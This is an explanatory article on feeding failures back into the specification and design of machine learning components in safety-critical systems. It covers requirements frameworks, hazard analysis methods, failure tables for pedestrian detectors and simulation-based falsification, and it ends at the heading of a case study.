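# Feeding failures back into the specification and design of machine learning components in safety-critical systems

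## How learned components break the usual order of specification, design and testing

A machine learning (ML) component gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. To build the pedestrian detector in a car's automatic braking system, for example, engineers give a neural network many labelled camera images, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels. Developers now use ML components in medical imaging, robotics, avionics and self-driving vehicles. Many of these systems are safety-critical, meaning that a malfunction can injure people or damage property or the environment.

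Nobody can write down in advance everything a pedestrian detector should do or every way it will go wrong. Engineers learn much of this from failures found in analysis, testing and use. A failure condition is a describable set of circumstances in which the component's output is wrong in a way that matters for safety, such as "children in dark clothing at dusk". Once engineers know of one, they can collect different training data, redesign the system, rewrite the specification or restrict where the system may operate, and then test again. This repeated cycle of specification, design and testing is the development loop, and it fits poorly with the way safety engineers have traditionally worked.

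### The V-model

Safety engineers start from what could hurt someone. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe when its risk, which is never zero, is below the level that society tolerates.

The usual development process for safety-critical systems is the V-model, named after the shape of its diagram. On the descending left arm, engineers identify hazards, estimate the risks, choose safeguards and turn these into requirements, which they then break down into a design with requirements for each part. At the bottom, they build the parts. On the rising right arm, they test the parts, and then the assembled system, against what they wrote on the left. For automatic braking, the hazard is a collision with someone crossing the road, so the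 car is required not to hit pedestrians. Engineers derive from this requirement the deceleration that the brakes must deliver and the minimum distance at which the detector must report the person. They later check these figures in track tests.

The usual order is meant to save money, because an error in the requirements costs far more to repair if it surfaces during final testing than if engineers catch it while analysing the requirements. Conventional projects do revise earlier work, and software teams have newer methods such as DevOps, which makes continuous improvement part of both development and operation. Still, the V-model is meant to avoid late changes to the requirements.

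The right arm contains verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it serves its safety purpose in the world. ML developers use "validation" differently. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021) point out that "model validation" in ML means the frequent checks a development team runs during training to tune the training algorithm, whereas in software engineering validation is an independent assessment of whether the system meets its users' needs. A detector can therefore have an excellent validation score without having had that independent assessment.

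### Data in place of a written specification

In the V-model, the tests on the right arm check a component against its specification on the left arm. Conventional components have written functional specifications, but ML components largely lack them. The National Academies observe that the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) goes further and suggests that even the model's structure and training settings could count as detailed requirements.

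Berry's *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* explains why it is hard to write a specification for a learned component, using the example "Return only images that contain stop signs". Everyone understands this sentence, but it gives a programmer no procedure for picking out all such images and no others. Berry also discusses a proposal by Rahimi and colleagues, who would require a pedestrian detector to recognise people on foot, on scooters and in wheelchairs. This is an improvement because a tester can check each case, but the list has no obvious end, since somebody on crutches or under a large umbrella is a pedestrian too.

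No team can record every possible combination of camera image and lidar reading (lidar measures distance with laser light), so training data always leave gaps, and safety depends on an assumption about how the component behaves in those gaps. The National Academies describe this assumption as a kind of smoothness, meaning that for an input between two training examples, the component should give an answer between their labels. This is inherently difficult to achieve with some learning algorithms, and for images the meaning of "between" is not even obvious.

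Training rarely removes every error on the training data, and even if it did, that would not guarantee correct outputs on new images. The National Academies compare an error rate of 5 per cent, which counts as excellent on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety engineers can demand of critical subsystems. The comparison is rough, because a car's camera sees the same pedestrian many times, so one wrong answer need not cause an accident, and because safety standards usually count failures per hour of operation instead of errors per image. But the gap is enormous, and the committee considers it essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. Engineers therefore have to expect wrong outputs and design the rest of the system to cope with them, for example by making the car slow down when the camera cannot identify an object ahead.

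Learned components fit awkwardly into the V-model because their errors are unevenly distributed, and it is hard to tell beforehand where they will occur. Training tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones. A network can also learn accidental patterns in its data. One system that had to tell bears from dogs, for example, turned out to rely on snow in the background. A medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may do worse at a veterans' hospital, where the mix of patients is different. Engineers cannot find such weaknesses by reading the network as they would read a program, and methods of mathematical proof cover only narrow kinds of disturbance and do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore has to rely on testing, and the team first learns during testing what behaviour it had specified through its data.

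Ashmore and colleagues draw the life cycle of an ML component as a spiral. Engineers manage data, train a model, verify it and deploy it. If verification fails, they return to the data or the training.

Deciding whether a component has failed requires a statement of what should be true in the world outside it, as well as a good measurement of its performance. Berry imagines a stop-sign finder that receives 1,000 images, 200 of which contain a stop sign. It returns 400 images, 190 of which contain one. Its recall, the share of the true cases that it finds, is 190/200 or 95 per cent. Its precision, the share of its answers that are correct, is 190/400 or 47.5 per cent. This may be acceptable if the purpose is to collect training images, since people can remove the mistakes and have only 400 images to look through. In a moving car, nobody has time to check, and a component with the same precision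 would cause needless stops and rear-end collisions because more than half of its reports would be wrong.

### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

Software researchers worked out a way to state this before deep learning existed. Zave dates its mature form to "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", which she and Michael Jackson published in 1997; Gunter, Gunter and colleagues (2000), in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*, later condensed it together with them. The framework separates the machine from its environment and sorts statements into three kinds:

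- A requirement (R) is a property that must hold in the world, such as "the vehicle does not hit pedestrians".
- A domain assumption (D) is a statement about the environment on which the safety claim depends, such as "pedestrians are visible at 35 m".
- A specification (S) describes what the machine must do. For Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, it should give the implementer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment.

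The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary that draws on the 1997 paper, distinguishes domain assumptions from requirements by grammatical mood. Domain assumptions are indicative, meaning that they describe the environment as it is with or without the machine, while requirements are optative and describe the environment as people would like the machine to make it.

The relation between the three is

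D, S ⊨ R

which means that in every situation where the assumptions are true and the machine behaves as specified, the requirement holds as well. (Some authors write ⊢ for ⊨.) The operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system should work, such as road type, weather and time of day, belongs to D. It is the part of D that the designers choose.

An aircraft accident shows what the formula is good for. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, take the case from Jackson. A pilot landed on a wet runway and tried to engage reverse thrust, the control system refused, and the aircraft overshot. The reasoning behind the system had four steps:

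- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- D1: the aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
- D2: the wheel sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- S: the system permits reverse thrust if and only if it receives pulses.

S and D2 imply that reverse thrust is available exactly when the wheels turn. Under D1, the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway, so R follows. This reasoning is valid, and the software would have passed a test against S, so verification had no error to find. Validation could have found one, because D1 was false. The aircraft was hydroplaning, so it moved while its wheels did not turn.

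In that example engineers could at least establish S by reading the program, which they cannot do with a learned component. Berry includes the training data in S and adds to D the assumption that those data are true and representative of the world. Engineers then have to measure whether the component satisfies its specification, and the result is a percentage, while the formula requires a yes or a no. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a requirements framework for ML that uses the same formula, also emphasizes D. It attributes many failures to domain assumptions that engineers left underspecified, or that did not hold or stopped holding as the world changed.

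### Where a failure can go back to

Godfrey and colleagues write that if the argument from D and S to R fails, engineers can strengthen the specification, weaken the requirement, or strengthen the domain assumptions. Strengthening an assumption means assuming more, so the claim covers a narrower range of situations.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road, where it can brake at 5 m/s². The specification requires the detector to report a pedestrian at 35 m, and the brakes act 0.3 seconds later. The car covers about 4 m before the brakes act and 19 m while braking, so it can stop in roughly 23.5 m, within the 35 m available. In a test at dusk, in rain, the detector doesn't report a child-sized dummy in a dark coat until the car is 20 m away, and the car hits the dummy at about 21 km/h.

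The team can change the machine (S) in several ways. It can collect images of children at dusk in rain and retrain the detector, or it can add a thermal camera. It can also have the car slow to 40 km/h in such conditions, so that it stops in about 16 m and detection at 20 m is early enough. This last change repairs a failure of the ML component without altering the component itself. The spiral of Ashmore and colleagues is easy to misread on this point, because returning to the data or the training always changes S, but only one part of it.

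The team might now restate the requirement (R) to say that the car never hits a pedestrian at more than 25 km/h. The same test would then count as a pass, even though the car has not changed and still knocked down the dummy. This looks like cheating, and may be, but the car could never have avoided somebody who steps out from behind a van five metres ahead, and engineers cannot design towards a requirement that no machine can meet. Whether the weaker requirement is acceptable depends on how much risk society tolerates, which the test cannot determine.

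*Narrow the assumptions (D).* The team can exclude rain after dusk from the ODD. The claim D, S ⊨ R is true again as far as this failure goes, and nobody has improved anything. The total probability of a collision makes this plain:

P(hit) = P(hit | D) · P(D) + P(hit | not D) · P(not D)

The safety claim covers only P(hit | D), so narrowing D to exclude wet evenings moves them into P(hit | not D), which the claim doesn't cover. If the car is driverless and stays parked in the rain, people are safer. If a human drives on with the system switched off, the child may be worse off than before, because the system would at least have braked, even if late.

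Narrowing D also adds work in S, because something has to detect when the car has left its ODD. The National Academies give the example of a car designed for freeways in daytime and good weather, which could use satellite positioning to check its location and computer vision to check for fog. If the vision component is learned, it will also make errors, and each departure it misses leaves the car in conditions that no safety claim covers.

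Engineers can also assume less. Godfrey and colleagues advise considering how likely each domain assumption is to be false, and how serious the consequences would be, when deciding whether the machine should guard against that failure. Where power cuts are common, for example, a traffic light needs a battery so that it can still flash red in all directions. For the braking car, this would mean dropping the assumption that pedestrians are visible at 35 m and choosing a speed to suit the distance at which the sensors can currently detect them.

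### The National Academies' findings of 2025

When training data serve as the specification of an ML component, engineers have to specify the data. The National Academies conclude that they need to specify how much training data the component needs and the dimensions along which those data must vary. In the procedure they describe, engineers divide the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a crosswalk. For each scenario, they collect some exploratory data and plot a learning curve, which shows accuracy against the amount of training data. They set an accuracy target, stricter where an error would do more harm, and use the curve to estimate how much data they need. In setting the target, they weigh the cost of more data against the errors that would remain and the cost of catching those errors elsewhere in the system. A separate team writes its own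 data requirements for verification and validation. If independent teams arrive at similar requirements, that is some evidence that the requirements are sound.

The National Academies committee argues that this approach is promising but reports no trial comparing it with ordinary practice. It lists ten research gaps, including the need for tools to specify data requirements, benchmark data sets that divide a task into scenarios and state the severity of harm in each, and methods for evaluating whole systems throughout their life instead of models in isolation. It also asks for metrics that fit particular scenarios, because general performance scores are not enough to judge safety. The committee writes that methods for proving properties of neural networks remain orders of magnitude behind the perception models in current use.

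A data specification, however careful, reflects what engineers knew when they wrote it. Many systems work in open environments, where new kinds of vehicle or new diseases appear even within the intended operating conditions. The National Academies therefore find that such systems need an "outer loop". In this loop, the system detects something novel, and engineers characterise it, collect training and verification data for it, retrain the component and, where necessary, change how the vehicle plans its path around it. Revisiting the specification thus becomes a permanent part of operation, whereas work after release in the V-model is mostly maintenance.

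The outer loop depends on noticing novelty, and the committee is least reassuring about this. A network learns to represent only the features its training task required. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in a feature that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it as familiar and raise no alarm. Engineers can estimate how often this happens by keeping some known novelties out of training and counting how many the detector misses. The estimate is valid only if those novelties resemble future ones, and the committee states that engineers cannot test this before deployment. The same problem affects detecting departures from the ODD, although having independent teams collect the test data can reduce it. Part of D in the formula therefore stays unchecked until the system is in use, and an accident may be the first evidence that it is wrong.

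## Hazard analysis: predicting how a learned component can fail

Experts can predict many failures before there is anything to test. In a hazard analysis, a group of engineers works through a description of the system, considers at each point what could go wrong, and writes down the cause, the possible harm and a countermeasure. A failure they foresee at this stage takes little work to address.

Engineers developed the common hazard analysis methods for chemical plants, electronic hardware and complex control systems, where they looked mainly for parts that break and for flows or commands that go wrong. The methods need some adapting for machine learning, because a pedestrian detector can miss a child even when its camera, processor and software all work as built.

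### Failures in which nothing is broken

Carmakers have a standard for this kind of failure, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Its goal is that functional insufficiencies should cause no unreasonable risk. These are limits of the specification or of performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. The standard complements the older ISO 26262, which covers hazards that arise when a system deviates from its specified behaviour, for example because of a software bug or a failed sensor.

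*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) distinguishes insufficiencies of specification, such as a cruise control with an incomplete specification of the distance to the car in front, from performance insufficiencies, such as a radar with too short a range. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) applies the same distinction to object detectors. The specification is insufficient if engineers specify a detection range that is too short for the ODD, and the performance is insufficient if the detector finds too few of the obstacles within its range.

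In terms of the formula D, S ⊨ R, an insufficiency of specification means that a machine could meet S perfectly and still violate R. With a performance insufficiency, S may be good enough, but the machine does not meet it. The two are harder to tell apart in a learned component because its training data are part of S. If a detector misses wheelchair users and its data set contained none, the failure could be classed as either. The team will collect more images in both cases, but it should also check whether its written definition of "pedestrian" includes wheelchair users, because if it doesn't, the testers may not check whether the detector finds them.

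A triggering condition is a circumstance in the environment that turns a functional insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) mentions unusual road users, weather and glare. CCAM Taxonomy's *Triggering condition* (2024) gives the example of an emergency braking system on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes.

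A triggering condition is usually a combination of factors. For a missed detection, Czarnecki and Kuwajima include the missed object and whatever helped to hide it, such as bad weather or an odd appearance. They also separate conditions that affect the sensors from those that determine whether the resulting behaviour causes harm. The colour of an obstacle, for instance, changes the camera image but not the force of a collision. Road friction strongly affects the outcome, though it plays no part in their camera example. An analyst studying why a detector misses people can therefore leave friction out, but has to include it when estimating the harm.

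Whether a learned component's errors hurt anyone depends on which inputs produce them and how long they last, and an error rate includes neither. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) therefore proposes an analysis that begins with the insufficiencies, treats them as the failure modes and works back to their causes. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues instead that the existing analyses should apply. It accepts that some faults, such as a fault in the training set, are peculiar to ML, but argues that they can only raise the component's error rate, and that the result is an incorrect output for some input, as in most software failures. This is true of a single output, but it doesn't account for which inputs fail or for how long.

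### Failure modes, guide words and control actions

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts of a system. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) describe the steps in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. Engineers divide the system into components and assign each one its function. They list the ways each function could fail, with the cause and effect of each failure. They then score severity, probability of occurrence and detectability, in this paper from 1 to 5, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 125. Finally, they choose countermeasures, starting with the failures that have the highest numbers.

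These numbers look more exact than they are, because a severity of 4 is not twice as bad as a severity of 2. The direction of a scale can also cause problems. FMEA teams normally give a high detectability score to causes that are hard to detect, so that hidden problems get priority. Sulaman and colleagues print their scale the other way round, which would give priority to the causes that are easiest to detect.

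Their analysis of a forward collision avoidance system also shows what an unadapted FMEA leaves out. The row for object detection by radar or camera has a risk priority number of 18, compared with 80 for a failed switch between automatic and manual braking. It gives the cause of failure as a software defect or a device fault, and does not mention dusk, rain or dark clothing. For a learned detector, such conditions belong in the cause column, and the occurrence score has to combine how often the condition arises with how often the detector fails in it.

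Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1970s. A team of experts divides the system into nodes, each with a function, and combines the attributes of each node with short guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "early" and "part of". Each combination describes a possible deviation from the design, and the team looks for its causes, hazards and mitigations. A variant called SHARD follows the flow of data between functions. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) adapts SHARD to a medical robot, where the guide word "value" covers misinterpreted sensor data as well as excessive physical force.

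*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extends HAZOP to how a component is made. Its example is an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a learned object detector. At the level of the whole system, "no action" in the data flow from the camera leads to an erratic trajectory, which a second, acoustic guidance system could prevent. At the next level, the nodes are development steps, such as data collection and labelling. "Less", which could mean too little water in a chemical plant, here means too little data. At this level, the team traced low accuracy to labelling mistakes, among other causes. The third level covers the inside of the network, such as the layers that extract features from the image.

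System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the top. Analysts define the accidents they want to prevent and draw the system as a set of control loops, in which controllers issue commands and receive feedback. They identify the commands that would be unsafe, work out how each could come about, and derive safety requirements. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which for automatic braking are as follows:

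- The system does not brake although a pedestrian is ahead.
- It brakes although the road is clear.
- It brakes too late.
- It releases the brakes too soon.

In this scheme, the detector supplies feedback to the braking controller but issues no commands, so it enters the analysis as a possible cause. This is particularly helpful for the last item. An engineer who studies the detector alone will probably think of pedestrians it never detects, but may not think of one it detects, loses for half a second and detects again while the car is already braking. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) gives a similar reason for using STPA alongside FMEA and other methods. In the self-driving car company's own judgement, STPA may be better at finding dangerous interactions between components.

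### A failure table for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, on a dry road. Its brakes act 0.5 seconds after the detector reports a pedestrian, and then slow the car at 7 m/s². The stopping distance is

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 6.9 + 13.8 ≈ 21 m

A pedestrian first becomes visible at 35 m. The car covers the 14 m between these two points in about one second, and a detector that processes ten images a second has about ten frames in which to report the person. With these figures, a short failure table might look like this:

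| Failure | Possible triggering condition | Effect | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Dark coat at dusk | The car does not brake and hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h | Limit the share of approaches with no report before 21 m, separately for each listed condition |
| Late | Legs hidden by a parked car | With a first report at 15 m, the car hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h | Report the pedestrian within 1 s of becoming visible at 35 m |
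| False | Life-size figure on a poster | The car brakes for nobody, and the car behind may run into it | Brake only after three reports in a row, and limit false braking per distance driven |
| Misplaced | Sloping road that distorts the distance estimate | If the car brakes at the last moment and the estimate is 3 m too long, it hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h | Limit the distance error and add that limit to the stopping distance |

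The rows affect one another. Waiting for three consecutive reports filters out brief false detections, but it takes at least another 0.2 seconds, in which the car travels 2.8 m. The first report therefore has to come by the eighth frame. The detector's developers cannot decide by themselves how to weigh a possible rear-end collision against a possible collision with a pedestrian.

### When misses persist

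Suppose the detector misses a visible pedestrian in 20 per cent of frames. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability that it misses all ten is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about 1 in 10 million. If the misses are fully correlated, so that a detector that misses the first frame misses all the others too, the probability is 20 per cent, or one approach in five. Both detectors have the same miss rate per frame.

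Real detectors lie somewhere in between, but independence is a poor assumption. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, with the same coat against the same dark hedge. Imagine a detector that misses 10 per cent of frames in ordinary conditions and 90 per cent when the pedestrian wears dark clothes at dusk, and suppose that one approach in eight is of the second kind. The average is still 20 per cent. The probability of ten misses in a row is now

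1/8 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.044

or about 1 in 23, and practically all of it comes from dusk. Even this calculation treats frames within each condition as independent, which is probably too generous.

A requirement such as "the detector shall find pedestrians in at least 80 per cent of frames" is therefore almost useless for safety, because all three detectors satisfy it. The requirement has to name the conditions that make misses persist, and limit the failed approaches in each. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give a suitable form for this limit. They point out that a car can make up for a single missed frame by braking harder afterwards, but may be unable to make up for a long series. They define a hazardous error pattern, such as the total time for which the detector loses an obstacle during an approach, whether in one stretch or several, and require that it occur at no more than a stated rate.

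The failure rate stated for a condition depends on how common the condition is. If the team tolerates one failed approach in 10,000 overall, and dark clothing at dusk accounts for 1 per cent of approaches, the detector may fail in at most one in 100 of those approaches, even if it never fails in the others. The tolerable overall rate should follow from the risk that the whole vehicle is allowed to pose. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO 21448 suggests breaking such a vehicle-level criterion down into component performance for the more automated cars, but is vague about how.

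### Trials of the methods

A hazard analysis is hard to evaluate because nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare it with, but researchers can apply two methods to the same system and compare the results. Sulaman and colleagues did this for a collision avoidance system, which they did not study as an ML system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, but only 13 were common to both, so there were 30 distinct hazards. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods give similar results, yet each method missed more than a quarter of the 30 hazards (nine for FMEA and eight for STPA). Differences between the analysts may explain part of the gap, because the results depend on the analyst as well as the method.

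There is less evidence on learned components. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 papers, selected from 144, that combined STPA with learning-enabled or autonomous systems. Nearly all of these studies analysed only the system in operation. Only two also modelled the development process, where many of an ML component's faults originate. Almost all the studies produced safety requirements, but the survey's table lists only four that also derived test cases from the analysis.

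The same team proposed an extension, DeepSTPA, which models the layers of the network and adds control loops for preparing data or simulations, for training and for evaluation. They tried it on an emergency braking system that learns in simulation by trial and error, using rewards. They identified unsafe actions by the developers that an analysis of the finished car alone would have missed, such as writing a reward function that leaves out a secondary goal.

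The DeepSTPA paper compares its method with an earlier STPA of emergency braking in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022), which assessed how applicable those four methods were to autonomous vehicles. It rates the ordinary STPA as identifying hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively", though DeepSTPA took more time and effort. The paper gives no counts, and no independent analysts took part. Some of the resulting requirements, such as augmenting the training data or balancing exploration against exploitation, are ordinary advice on training. They may well help, but a tester could not use them to decide whether the car is safe enough.

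Language models might do some of this work. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine recent models on hazard analyses from industrial car projects. Certified safety engineers wrote the 3,000 cases in its dataset, 1,000 of which formed the test set. Given a driving scenario, each model had to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, then rate severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well people can still avoid the harm). Under ISO 26262, these ratings determine whether a case needs an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) and, if so, which level from A to D. The level sets how strict the safety requirements must be.

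The models were poor at the rating. Wu and colleagues scored them with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, combines precision and recall, and gives rare and common classes equal weight. The best result for the ASIL was 0.261. A few simple rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, reached 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first mostly made the results worse. The share of cases with a real ASIL that they wrongly placed below A rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent. For comparison, two engineers who reviewed the cases independently agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations, although reviewing an existing analysis is probably easier than writing one.

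Most models' descriptions named nearly everyone at risk, but the best score for matching the experts' chain of events was 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that the models generally do well at generating hazardous events. Another language model gave these scores, after the researchers had checked it against engineers' ratings of 180 outputs. In one case the experts described a car that accelerates unexpectedly on a downhill road towards a vehicle 33 m ahead, but the model described a straight road and left out the slope and the distance.

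All 3,000 cases concern one malfunction, unintended drive force or torque, so the study did not test the analysis of an ML component. Its result is still discouraging for that use, because the models tended to leave out the curve, the slippery surface or the poor visibility, and such details are often the triggering condition in an analysis of a learned detector. For now, a language model looks more useful for suggesting extra rows for an engineer to check than for deciding how much each row matters.

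### How developers specify safety requirements now

A row in a failure table helps only if someone turns it into a requirement that developers can build to and testers can check. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed the literature on this step in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*. They examined SACE, an assurance process that passes safety requirements down from a whole autonomous system to its parts, and AMLAS, an assurance process for the ML components among those parts. They found that neither has detailed guidance on how to write a clear ML safety requirement, judge it, or show its connection to the system requirement above it.

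In much of the work that Shahbeigi and Hawkins review, engineers settle for partial specification. Since nobody can define "pedestrian" completely, they write down some properties that must hold and leave the rest to the data. The data must then meet requirements too, such as being relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Checking these requires a benchmark, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one framework that supplied one. Labels can also be unreliable. In one experiment they cite, people who labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, agreed with themselves only 81 per cent of the time on average.

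Robustness requirements, which call for a component to keep working when conditions vary, have no agreed formal definition. One group proposed human perception as the standard, so that the component should recognise an object in a distorted image if a human driver can. Other researchers want the requirement to specify weather, time of day and road type. The survey supports this with the example of a missed speed limit sign, which matters less on an empty highway than on a busy one. It also notes that high recall does not make a component safe, the same difficulty as with the 20 per cent miss rate.

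Shahbeigi and Hawkins found few practical solutions for traceability, the ability to follow a requirement from the system down to the component and back. Each retraining can loosen the connection between a requirement and what the network does. They recommend satisfaction arguments, which explain why meeting the lower requirement is enough to meet the higher one. The stopping-distance calculation is a small satisfaction argument, because it explains why a report within one second prevents a collision at 50 km/h. If somebody later fits weaker brakes or raises the speed limit, the team can see which figure no longer holds. The survey covers published research, so it does not show how many companies already do something similar internally.

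### What the experts miss, and how tests correct the table

Experts can list only the failures they can imagine, but a network can fail for reasons they would not think of. An engineer would be unlikely to predict, for example, that a network would recognise an animal by the snow behind it. Even foreseeable causes produce too many combinations to examine. Four kinds of failure, five levels of light, five types of weather, six kinds of pedestrian, four kinds of clothing and four degrees of concealment already make 9,600 combinations. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes this combinatorial explosion as a weakness of HAZOP, along with its dependence on the analyst's skill and the team's cooperation. Teams therefore have to choose which combinations to examine, and that choice is also limited by what they can imagine.

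Experts also cannot determine a particular network's failure rates by analysis alone. A team can say that dark clothing at dusk will probably cause misses, but it needs measurements to know whether they occur in 2 per cent of approaches or 35 per cent.

Tests can supply both the missing rows and the missing numbers, and the table is a good place to start planning the tests. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that triggering events engineers have identified for perception can serve as test scenarios. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* for a collision avoidance function they had built into a hardware-in-the-loop platform, which runs real hardware with simulated inputs.

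One example is the late detection of the child-sized dummy in a dark coat, at dusk and in rain. If the table lists dark coats and dusk but not rain or children, the engineers should vary one condition at a time to find out which ones matter, and then add the combination as a triggering condition. They should replace the guessed occurrence score with the measured share of failed approaches, and include a confidence bound because a few dozen runs leave a wide margin of error. They should also recalculate the effect and revise the requirement for these conditions to match.

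A test can also show that a suspected condition does no harm. The team should keep that condition's row in the FMEA worksheet and record which version of the network passed, because the condition could still plausibly cause a failure after retraining, and the old result isn't evidence about the new version. Sulaman and colleagues recommend updating the worksheet regularly to support maintenance. For a component that changes with every retraining, the natural time to update it is before each new version goes into the car.

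## Searching for failures in simulation and retraining on them

A computer can try thousands of combinations of light, weather and position in a simulator, including many that no expert would think to list in a failure table. Falsification is an automated search for counterexamples, meaning concrete cases within the stated assumptions where the system violates a requirement. It usually relies on closed-loop simulation, where the component's outputs steer the vehicle and affect what its camera sees next. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that the search need not be exhaustive, because a single counterexample proves that the system can fail. If the search finds none, the system may still fail under untested conditions.

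Falsification also works without a complete specification of the learned component. The requirement that an aircraft stay near the runway centreline is easy to state, and a simulator can measure whether the aircraft meets it.

### Describing the environment and scoring a run

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit for this kind of search, built at the University of California, Berkeley. The user supplies a simulator, a description of the environment and a requirement. VerifAI then repeatedly picks a set of conditions, runs the simulation, scores the result and stores the conditions of each failure in an error table.

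The search varies meaningful quantities, such as the time of day or the position of a parked car, rather than individual pixels. Small pixel changes can also fool a network, but the resulting images may never occur in practice. Engineers can recreate a counterexample such as "2 pm, no clouds", and those conditions could easily occur.

Users can describe the environment in Scenic, a programming language whose programs define probability distributions over scenes. For the braking car, a Scenic program might place a child anywhere between 20 and 50 m ahead, choose a time between 4 pm and 8 pm, and rule out scenes in which the child overlaps a parked car. Each run gives a different scene that satisfies these conditions. *FaultGene* (2026) used a language model to write Scenic tests, and 96 per cent of them compiled after fine-tuning and automatic correction. This makes test writing faster, but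 an engineer still has to decide whether the scenes belong to the ODD.

The requirement is a formula in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. If e(t) is an aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, then

□ (|e(t)| ≤ 1.5)

means that the aircraft always stays within 1.5 m of it. A simulator could report only whether a run satisfied this formula, but then the search would have nothing to go on until it happened to find a failure. VerifAI therefore also calculates a robustness score, ρ, which for this formula is the smallest margin that remained at any moment:

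ρ = min over t of (1.5 − |e(t)|)

An aircraft that strays by a maximum of 1.2 m scores 0.3, and one that strays by a maximum of 4 m scores −2.5. A positive score means the run met the requirement. A score just above zero means it nearly failed, so similar conditions are worth trying next.

The score's usefulness depends on what it measures. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) required a self-driving car to keep more than 2.5 m between its centre and a pedestrian. The car's centre is 2.1 m from its front bumper but 0.95 m from its side, so a pedestrian 2.3 m from the centre gets a score of −0.2 whether they are 20 cm in front of the bumper or 1.35 m from the side.

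### Choosing the next run

VerifAI offers several samplers, which are methods for choosing the conditions of the next run. Three of them matter for the aircraft study below.

Random sampling draws each run independently from the distribution defined by the Scenic program, so the share of runs that fail is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under that distribution. However, the sampled points tend to cluster and leave gaps.

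Halton sampling takes values from a fixed sequence that fills the range evenly. For a single parameter, the sequence can start at 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8 of the range, so for a time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the first runs would use noon, 9 am, 3 pm, 7.30 am and 1.30 pm. This covers the range with relatively few runs, but does not use the scores to choose the next values.

Cross-entropy sampling starts from the distribution in the program, runs some tests, shifts the distribution towards the conditions with the lowest scores, and repeats. This produces many failures quickly, but they tend to be similar, and the sampler may miss other kinds of failure once it has concentrated on one. The share of tests that fail also no longer estimates the failure rate, because the sampling favours conditions in which the system is likely to fail.

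In one demonstration, Dreossi and colleagues simulated a car that had to change lanes around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The falsifier varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the neural network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. An expert could have predicted this failure but probably would not have ranked it highly.

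Simulating a whole vehicle is slow, so some researchers first search for failures in a faster approximation of the system. The approximation can produce spurious counterexamples, which the real system handles correctly. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) runs each counterexample in the original model and, if it is spurious, excludes it and searches again.

### The TaxiNet study

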